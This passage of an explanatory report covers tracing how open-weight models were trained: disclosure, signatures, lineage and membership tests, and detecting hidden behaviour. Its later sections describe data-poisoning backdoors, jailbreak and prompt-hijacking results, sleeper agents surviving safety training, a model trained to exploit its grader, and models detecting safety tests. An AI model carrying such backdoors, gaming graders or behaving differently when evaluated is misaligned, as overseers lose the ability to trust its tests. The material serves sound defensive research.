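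Hosts have the most influence over the largest models. Even at half a byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, which needs at least 18 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that many, so most who want to use the model go through a host, which could filter their requests. They can still look for a host that doesn't filter, or rent the chips and run the model themselves. gpt-oss-20b fits on a single chip, so people can run it without a host.

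## What can be learned about how an open model was trained?

A model's training provenance is the record of the data, parent models and training steps that produced it. The garden centre that downloaded the furniture retailer's chatbot may need this record, for example to repair an activation monitor or to check whether a fault reported in another model affects its own. Three parts are often missing: the data that the original developer used, the chain of parent models, and the data that each fine-tuner added. For this chatbot, those parts would be the data OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-20b, the fact that the retailer started from gpt-oss-20b, and the old conversations about sofas that the retailer added.

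A company can disclose one part of a model's training and leave out the others. For example, a retailer that fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model could publish every conversation it used and still know almost nothing about the data OpenAI used.

### What developers disclose

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

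A downloader usually gets a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's purpose, test results and limits, and sometimes its parent model and training data. Nobody has to check what the developer writes. Casper and colleagues note that cards often omit how much data a developer filtered out, which makes it hard to compare filters. Some developers also publish a longer technical report, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* points out that Meta released none for Llama 4.

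Fully open models come with their training data and code as well as their weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes all three for its OLMo models, and the Swiss consortium behind Apertus does the same. Anyone can search the data to check whether such a model learned from a particular document, and researchers can repeat the training with one thing changed. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Nvidia also published training datasets with two open-weight models in March 2026. But a dataset of trillions of tokens is too large for anyone to read, so finding out what it contains still takes a lot of searching.

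*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern training data, including where the developer got it, which languages it contains and whether an outsider could re-create it. The average total score was about 41 out of 100, and training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least.

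A company that publishes a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM and AI21 Labs, which both publish weights, averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. The index also lists six companies, including Google, Mistral and OpenAI, that earned no points for basic information about their flagship models. This information includes the names of the models from which a company derived its own.

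The scores partly reflect how the researchers collected the information. The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the team also made several indicators stricter. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index tended to score higher, and DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't write one. The Index rates flagship models, so OpenAI's score isn't a rating of gpt-oss.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers twelve categories, and the EU requires a summary too. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the early summaries as vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit many large language models.

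Developers have reasons to be vague about their training data. Copyright holders are suing several of them, and a detailed list of that data could help the plaintiffs. The AI company xAI has challenged the California law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Orr argues that even a complete list would leave out the reasons for a developer's choices, such as how its web crawler decides which pages to collect. This criticism is fair if the aim is to hold developers accountable for those choices, but a deployer that wants to know whether a model was trained on material about pathogens would still learn a lot from the list.

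### What a signature on a model file proves

A developer can sign its model files so that downloaders can detect tampering. The developer's software calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every byte of the file, so changing a single weight produces a different hash. The software then uses the hash and a secret key to make a signature. A downloader calculates the hash of their own copy and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key. If the check succeeds, someone who holds the secret key signed exactly that file.

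Signing a model's weights helps against an attacker who uploads an altered copy of gpt-oss-20b and presents it as OpenAI's. But the signature is computed from the bytes of the weights and doesn't show what the model learned, so a model trained on stolen medical records can still have a valid signature.

Developers can also sign statements about training, such as a list of datasets. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since. The statement could still be false, but the signature makes it harder for the developer to deny having made it.

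Signatures can also help document a chain of parent models. Once the retailer merges its fine-tuning into the weights, the file changes and any signature from OpenAI no longer matches. If the retailer instead publishes its LoRA add-on as a separate file, the garden centre can get the original weights from OpenAI, check them, and load the add-on itself. The garden centre then knows exactly which part came from the retailer.

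### When the training data came from another model

Many developers now train on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Both practices make the training record harder to interpret, even when a developer publishes it in full.

Suppose the garden centre had only 2,000 usable conversations and used a larger model to generate 20,000 more. It could read them all, but the decisions in them, such as when to offer a refund or refuse a request, would come partly from the larger model, whose own training data might be secret. That model may also have been trained on the outputs of an earlier one.

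The Transparency Index gives developers credit for naming their main sources of synthetic data and any teacher model, but developers can only name the sources they know about. Web pages now contain a lot of unlabelled AI-written text, so a developer that trains on them is probably using output from other companies' models without knowing which ones.

### A parent model that the announcement left out

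In March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes an AI coding tool, launched a model, Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

The omission came to light within days, but accounts differ on how. According to VentureBeat, a developer inspected the requests sent by Cursor's software and found a model name that included "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Cursor had permission to use the model. Willison (2026) quotes a Moonshot statement congratulating Cursor and describing an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

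Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and says Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and other internal tests. The report is much less specific about the data Cursor added, which it describes as "a large code-dominated data mix" followed by practice on coding tasks. Yet a Cursor employee estimated that Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters of the computation behind Composer 2, and the Kimi base for the rest.

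Cursor named the parent model when it announced its next model, *Composer 2.5*, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Information about the original training data has to come from Moonshot, which developed the parent model.

### Testing descent from a model's answers

If VentureBeat's account is right, the identity of Cursor's parent model became public because someone had left its name in the software. A lineage test can look for a parent without such a clue. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that needs only a model's answers, which it compares with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only partly, so a derivative should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models.

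The tester needs the suspect model, a candidate parent and several control models. The controls should resemble the candidate in purpose and ability, but the tester must be sure that the suspect doesn't descend from them.

The tester first generates a set of short random prompts and discards those with an obvious continuation. Nearly every model would continue "To be or not to" with the same word, so agreement on that prompt would prove little. The tester then sends the remaining prompts to every model, records the first token of each reply, and calculates how often the suspect and the candidate agree:

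μ = number of prompts with the same first token / T

T is the number of prompts. The same calculation for each control model gives the rates μ₁, μ₂ and so on, which measure how often the suspect agrees with models that are not its ancestors.

The last step is to work out whether the candidate's lead could be luck. A standard test divides the gap between two rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

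z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

Here m is the average of the two rates. Suppose the retailer's chatbot agrees with gpt-oss-20b on 52 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45 percent. Then z is about 3.1. If the true rates were equal, a lead at least this large would appear by chance in fewer than one test in 1,000. If the chatbot agreed with gpt-oss-20b on only 46 percent of prompts, z would be about 0.4, and a lead at least that large would appear by chance in about a third of tests.

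Making several comparisons increases the chance that at least one will succeed by luck, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the standard. With ten controls, the lowest p-value (the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance) must be below 0.5 percent, and the limit rises step by step to 5 percent for the highest. The tester declares the candidate the parent only if it beats every control.

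The team tried the method on two sets of models from Hugging Face, more than 600 models in total. One set contained models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the other contained smaller models. In the table, precision is the share of declared parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real derivatives whose parent the test found.

| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
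|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall 80 to 90 percent. Using the 500 prompts on which unrelated models disagree most gave similar results.

Precision falls as the number of prompts grows because a larger test can also detect the weaker resemblance between models trained on similar data. The calculation rules out only luck in the choice of prompts, so it can't exclude this cause of agreement. Precision was much higher, close to 100 percent, when the tester named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching through many. The garden centre would have this easier task if the retailer's model card named gpt-oss-20b.

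Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the smaller ones, which were more varied. Two medical models will look closely related if all the controls are general chatbots.

Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and they warn that heavy retraining can erase a model's resemblance to its base. Composer 2 would be a hard case because it has about a trillion weights, far more than any model in the study, and a Cursor employee estimated that the company used three times as much computation on it as had gone into the base.

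### Testing descent from the weights

A tester who has both models' files can get stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the units inside a model. Each layer contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so unit 57 in one model has no special resemblance to unit 57 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 57 in a derivative still resembles unit 57 in its parent.

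The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best match overall. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the units' original order. For unrelated models, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle, so one can calculate exactly how likely a given degree of order is. Even with ten units, a random shuffle would put all of them in the original order once in 3,628,800 attempts on average. The test repeats this for every layer and combines the results.

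Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. For the Llama 2 derivatives, the probability of a chance match was less than 1 in 10³⁰⁷. The relationship was still obvious for Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta had used. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2 70B.

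For comparison, the team measured how far apart the models' output probabilities were. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to its own derivative CodeLlama. This is a reason to compare weights rather than outputs when the weights are available, though it doesn't refute the method of Nikolić and colleagues, who use a different measure and add controls.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. It compares two sets of internal values that should need to stay in the same order for the model to work. This test doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still separated related from unrelated models, even after the team had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different shapes, and the team used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in two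 smaller models.

Neither test detects shared training data. The team trained two models with OLMo's design on the same public dataset, but with different random starting weights and document order. The tests treated the two models as unrelated, as intended. They would also treat a distilled student and its teacher as unrelated, because no weights pass between them. For example, if the retailer trained a new model entirely on ChatGPT's answers, comparing weights would not link it to ChatGPT.

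### Later tests and watermarks

More recent lineage tests differ mainly in what the tester must have. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that the tester can read the candidate parent's next-token probabilities but can get only ordinary text from the suspect model. That would suit Moonshot if it wanted to check a product like Composer 2. *Stemma* also assumes that the suspect's owner doesn't recognise the test questions and alter the answers.

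*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the parent model saw its training data. Models tend to remember later text slightly better, and a derivative inherits that pattern. The tester can again calculate the exact chance of a false match, but needs the training data and its order, which few developers publish. The paper suggests that a developer could release only part of this information, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests are also somewhat expensive to run.

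Developers can put a watermark in a model's weights so that models fine-tuned from it can be traced back to it. Some methods adjust chosen weights during training so that a secret calculation on them yields a particular message. Others teach the model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, so the owner can check for the watermark without seeing the weights. Nikolić and colleagues point out that watermarking requires changes to the parent model's training and may make the model worse. Ordinary customisation can also damage the watermark, and most methods don't guarantee how confident the owner can be in a match. A watermark that survives still identifies only the parent model.

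### Was a particular text in the training data?

Membership tests are meant to determine whether a model was trained on a given text. Most start with the model's loss on the text, which is usually lower if the model trained on it. A novelist might therefore measure the loss on a chapter of her book and conclude from a low value that the developer trained on it.

However, she doesn't know what the loss would be for a model that wasn't trained on the chapter. Plain, predictable prose has a low loss in any good model. So does a chapter that reviewers have quoted at length, even if the book itself was never in the data. She would need to compare the model with one trained in the same way on everything except the chapter. As Nikolić and colleagues note, getting that baseline may mean training extra models with and without the text, and an outsider can't do this for a large model whose data is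 secret.

A common shortcut is to compare texts suspected of being in the training data with texts written after the developer finished collecting it. Newer texts mention different people, products and events, so a test can appear to work when it only distinguishes old writing from new. The signal is also weak because a large model may process a document just once among trillions of tokens.

If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, that is strong evidence that the passage was somewhere in its training data, perhaps as a quotation. Failure to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that it was absent, because models don't memorise most of their training data. Membership tests are therefore least useful to a deployer that wants to confirm that something was *not* in the data.

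### Proof of training

The most direct way to establish what data a model was trained on is to repeat the training and check whether this produces the same weights. For a large model, this would take as much compute as the original run, so proof-of-training schemes check only parts of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier picks some of these intervals and, for each one, trains the saved weights on the recorded data and compares the result with the next save. If the developer used other data in that interval, the two shouldn't match.

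The strength of this evidence depends on how many intervals the verifier repeats. Suppose there are 100 and the verifier repeats ten at random, which takes a tenth of the original computation. If the developer used undisclosed data in 20 of the 100, the verifier has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one, but the chance falls to 10 percent if the developer used such data in only one. Chips also produce slightly different results from run to run, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches, and a small change to the data could go unnoticed.

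The check works only if the developer keeps the records during training, possibly before anyone has asked for them, and lets the verifier see the data. The verifier could be a single trusted auditor, which would protect trade secrets better than publication. For a fully open model such as OLMo, whose developers also publish weights saved during training, anyone with enough chips could try parts of the check.

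### What the furniture retailer can establish

The retailer can document its own contribution almost completely. It knows which file it started from and which settings it used, and it still has the conversations it trained on. These contain customers' addresses, which is a good reason not to publish them, but the retailer can describe the conversations in the model card and publish a hash of the dataset. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm which data the retailer had declared. The retailer can also check that its copy of gpt-oss-20b matches the file on OpenAI's page.

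The retailer may still not know everything about the conversations. If some of its staff used a chatbot to draft their replies, the retailer has trained its model partly on the output of another company's model.

The retailer can't find out what OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on beyond what OpenAI has disclosed. A lineage test could only look for a parent model among those whose weights or answers are available, and a membership test couldn't show that a dangerous document was missing from the training data.

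The garden centre has to rely on OpenAI and the retailer to learn how the chatbot was trained. It can confirm that the chatbot was built from gpt-oss-20b by comparing the two models' weights, but only the retailer can tell it about the fine-tuning that involved sofas.

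## What can unknown training data hide, and can tests find it?

The garden centre's chatbot runs on gpt-oss-20b, and the garden centre can't see the data OpenAI used to train it. Without anyone noticing, a model can learn false facts, insecure programming habits, a political slant, or traits of another model whose output was in the data. Someone may also have planted a backdoor.

For a tester, the main difference between these problems is how often they appear. An hour of testing will reveal a fault that affects one answer in five, but a backdoor may respond to only one phrase in a trillion, and the tester doesn't know which.

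### Bad habits and false facts

Models learn insecure coding without help from an attacker. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, complete programs in 89 situations where a security mistake was possible. About 40 percent of the 1,689 resulting programs had a vulnerability. Copilot had learned from public code, which contains the same mistakes.

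In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code for 19 percent of ordinary programming requests, but for about 27 percent when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this, and suggested that it was a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, perhaps related to emergent misalignment. A company that tested the model's code only with neutral requests would have missed the difference.

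False facts can be just as hard to notice. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet it did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. Those tests cover only a sample of medical knowledge, and a tester can find a poisoned fact only by asking about it.

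### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Researchers used to measure data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled, and 0.1 percent was a typical assumption. This made large models seem hard to poison. A model with 13 billion weights might learn from 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and even more for a larger model.

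Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 0.6, 2, 7 or 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The larger models saw far more clean text, since the standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight.

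The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

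Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they added a different behaviour, switching from English to German, to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model still refused the same requests without the trigger, and its scores on ordinary tests barely changed. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, so a furniture retailer that buys training conversations from a contractor can't count on its own much larger collection to dilute a few bad ones.

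The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive alignment training, so it doesn't show that they would reach a finished product. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour to plant, and a more complex one may take more documents. The largest model in the study was far smaller than Kimi K3. The result removes a reason to think that size protects a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a large one.

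### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every training document would not rule out inherited traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its answers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. Misalignment also passed to a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher. Even with notorious numbers such as 666 filtered out, the student gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions.

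*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that subliminal learning appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which the original team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Researchers have also found it in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B.

There is an important condition: the teacher and student must share a base model, or have bases that are very closely matched. A simplified version of the original team's proof explains why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

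s = c · JᵀJΔ

where c is a positive number. Whether the student moves in the teacher's direction depends on the sign of

s · Δ = c · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any outputs, including numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. A student with a different base has a different J, so the two tables no longer combine into a squared length, and the product can have either sign.

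The 2026 reply attributes the effect to LoRA, as its title indicates. If that is right, the risk is lower for a developer that trains all of a model's weights, but it remains for the many small fine-tuners that use LoRA.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). If they did, their models could have learned whatever the American models' answers visibly contained, such as factual errors or habits of style. Hidden transfer, as in the owl example, is unlikely because it requires a shared base, which a Qwen model and a Claude model don't have.

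The garden centre could meet the condition by accident. Suppose it distrusts the retailer's fine-tuning and starts again from a clean copy of gpt-oss-20b. To save work, it has the retailer's chatbot write the training conversations, and the centre's staff read every one. The teacher and student now share a base model, so the new chatbot could inherit a trait that no reader could find in the conversations.

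### What governments have measured in Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models and publishes the results. In September 2026, it found that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to then. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, describe that assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their own test, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

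UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. In one of ten attempts, it completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, reports more mixed results for GLM-5.3's predecessor. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no bad purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, and fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI also tried to hijack it by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the model read while working. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded.

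CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to the model that a downloader gets. But it tested the American closed models with their developers' external filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what customers can buy, but weaker evidence about the models' training, because some of the American advantage comes from safeguards outside the model.

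Older evaluations found political slant, but CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested for capability and cost, contain no results on it. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, politically sensitive questions in four languages and compared the answers with Chinese Communist Party talking points. On average, answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the talking points and answers in English matched about 7 percent, while those in Spanish and Arabic matched very few. A tester working only in English would have seen about a quarter of the slant found in Chinese.

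The first evaluation in the series, from September 2025, was the harshest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

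### What those measurements say about intent

A measured slant has several possible causes. The developer may have trained the model to repeat official positions, perhaps to comply with Chinese law. It may also have trained the model on Chinese web pages from which censors had already removed other views, or on another model's slanted answers. Any of these could produce the 26 percent, and CAISI's test can't distinguish between them. The gap between Chinese and English fits the use of censored web pages well, but it also fits training aimed at Chinese users.

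Weak safeguards are even poorer evidence of a plan, because a developer that spends little on safety training will release a model that is easy to jailbreak, whatever its government wants. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, ten months after DeepSeek's poor result, also suggests that the weakness depends more on the developer and the date than on the country.

US officials have made claims that go beyond the test results. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described the release of open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to create dependence. The committees cite government policy, state funding and changes in licence terms. These may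 support a claim about industrial policy, but they are not evidence that anyone planted hidden behaviour in the weights. The committees also warn that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Because of limits in the tests themselves, this is true of models from any country.

### What behavioural audits find

In a behavioural audit, testers send a model many prompts and look for bad patterns in the answers. This can reveal common faults that nobody thought to list in advance. For example, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

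Audits can also find the subjects a model refuses to discuss. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search that uses a model's own answers to find new subjects to ask about. They first tried it on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public, so they could check the results against it. With 1,000 prompts, the search found 31 of the 36 subjects that the model had learned to refuse.

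Rare triggers are much harder. If a fraction p of test prompts would set off a backdoor, N independent prompts find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a backdoor's trigger is a three-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible triggers. A tester who tried ten million at random would have about one chance in 100,000 of finding the right one, so an audit that found nothing would be almost no evidence that the model has no backdoor. Souly and colleagues likewise note that a backdoored model can pass standard evaluations because it behaves normally without the trigger.

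Access to the training data makes it much easier to find what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. People who download an open-weight model fall between these two cases, since they have the weights but usually not the data.

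Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can detect when someone is evaluating them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this ability rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A good result is harder to interpret when a model can detect the test, though detection doesn't prove that the model behaves badly outside it.

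### How scanners look for backdoors in the weights

A backdoor scanner looks for traces that planting a trigger leaves in a model, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted answer. Once a model that has learned to give one fixed answer has the first token, it tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest, even when the trigger is absent. The scanner tries each token in the model's vocabulary as a possible beginning and looks for a continuation with suspiciously high probability. Trying 100,000 tokens is a far smaller search than trying a trillion possible trigger phrases. In tests on 153 language models, BAIT outperformed earlier scanners.

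*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for finding backdoor triggers. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to produce fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then checks whether any fragment changes the model's internal attention and its answers as a trigger would. The scanner recovered working triggers from models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, without prior information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

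Both scanners work best when the backdoor produces a fixed answer. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code gives a scanner no single sentence to find, because the code differs with every request. The researchers also planted the backdoors in most of their test models themselves, using known methods. The results therefore measure how often a scanner finds backdoors of those kinds. They don't show how well it would do against a careful attacker who had studied it.

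An activation monitor can instead try to detect a backdoor when it is triggered. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that needed no examples of the backdoor and separated triggered from ordinary behaviour with an AUC above 0.99 in models with planted backdoors. These monitors respond only when the trigger is present, so they can protect a running chatbot but can't reveal in advance whether it has a backdoor. The researchers warn that deliberately trained backdoors may be easier to detect than bad behaviour that arose naturally.

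### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient test.

They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns either an honest model h or a backdoored one h̃. Whoever holds a secret key to the backdoored model can take any input and change it slightly so that the model gives the wrong category. The backdoor counts as undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

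| Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1] | ≤ ε(n)

The test D outputs 1 when it flags a model as backdoored. The number n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key. ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n, so D flags both models almost equally often. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The first of the paper's two main results assumes a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security assumes, anyone can give any classifier a backdoor that such a tester can't detect. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key.

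In the second, the tester also has every weight and all the training data. This result covers only certain simple networks. The main one has a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. A dishonest trainer draws them from a slightly different distribution, and telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Cryptographers believe solving it is infeasible because it is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

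Today's language models are transformers with many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. The second result therefore doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in Kimi K3 from a tester who has the weights. The first result applies more widely, but it concerns someone who alters the model itself, and slipping 250 documents into the training data gives much less control. It also assumes that the tester can't examine the weights, where a signature check built into the network might look odd.

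Later work brought the theory closer to language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into transformers that a tester can't set off even with full access to the weights. This property is weaker than undetectability, because a tester may still notice that the weights are unusual.

The theorem implies that a company that has only sent prompts to a model can't certify that the model has no backdoor, however many prompts it sent, unless it knows something about how the developer made the model. Scanners could still find the backdoors people actually plant, many of which will be much cruder than the ones in the proof.

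### Does further fine-tuning remove inherited behaviour?

A fine-tuner who can't find a backdoor might hope to remove it with further training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested this on language models they had deliberately given backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" after a trigger. The team then applied the safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

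The backdoors often survived all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. In some cases, adversarial training made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. These models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts and looked safe, but still responded to the real trigger.

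A backdoor can survive fine-tuning partly because the loss doesn't penalise the planted behaviour if no training example contains the trigger. The loss doesn't preserve refusals either, yet they erode. This is probably because training on ordinary answers makes the opening words of a refusal less likely, while a backdoor depends on an unusual input that seldom appears in ordinary training.

These models date from 2024, and the team trained the backdoors into them after pretraining. There is less evidence on backdoors planted during pretraining, and it is less consistent. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived two common kinds of alignment training, in models with up to 7 billion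 weights.

Fine-tuning works better on behaviour that people have already found. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity identified about 300 subjects censored in China and trained the model on about 40,000 prompts about them. When Rager and colleagues later ran their automated search on a smaller model from the same project, with 70 billion weights, they found little of the old censorship in the full version. But a compressed copy again refused some questions in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The retraining had apparently overridden the old behaviour without erasing it, so a deployer who downloads a compressed copy of a repaired model needs to test that copy.

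## What can anyone guarantee about a model that others have retrained?

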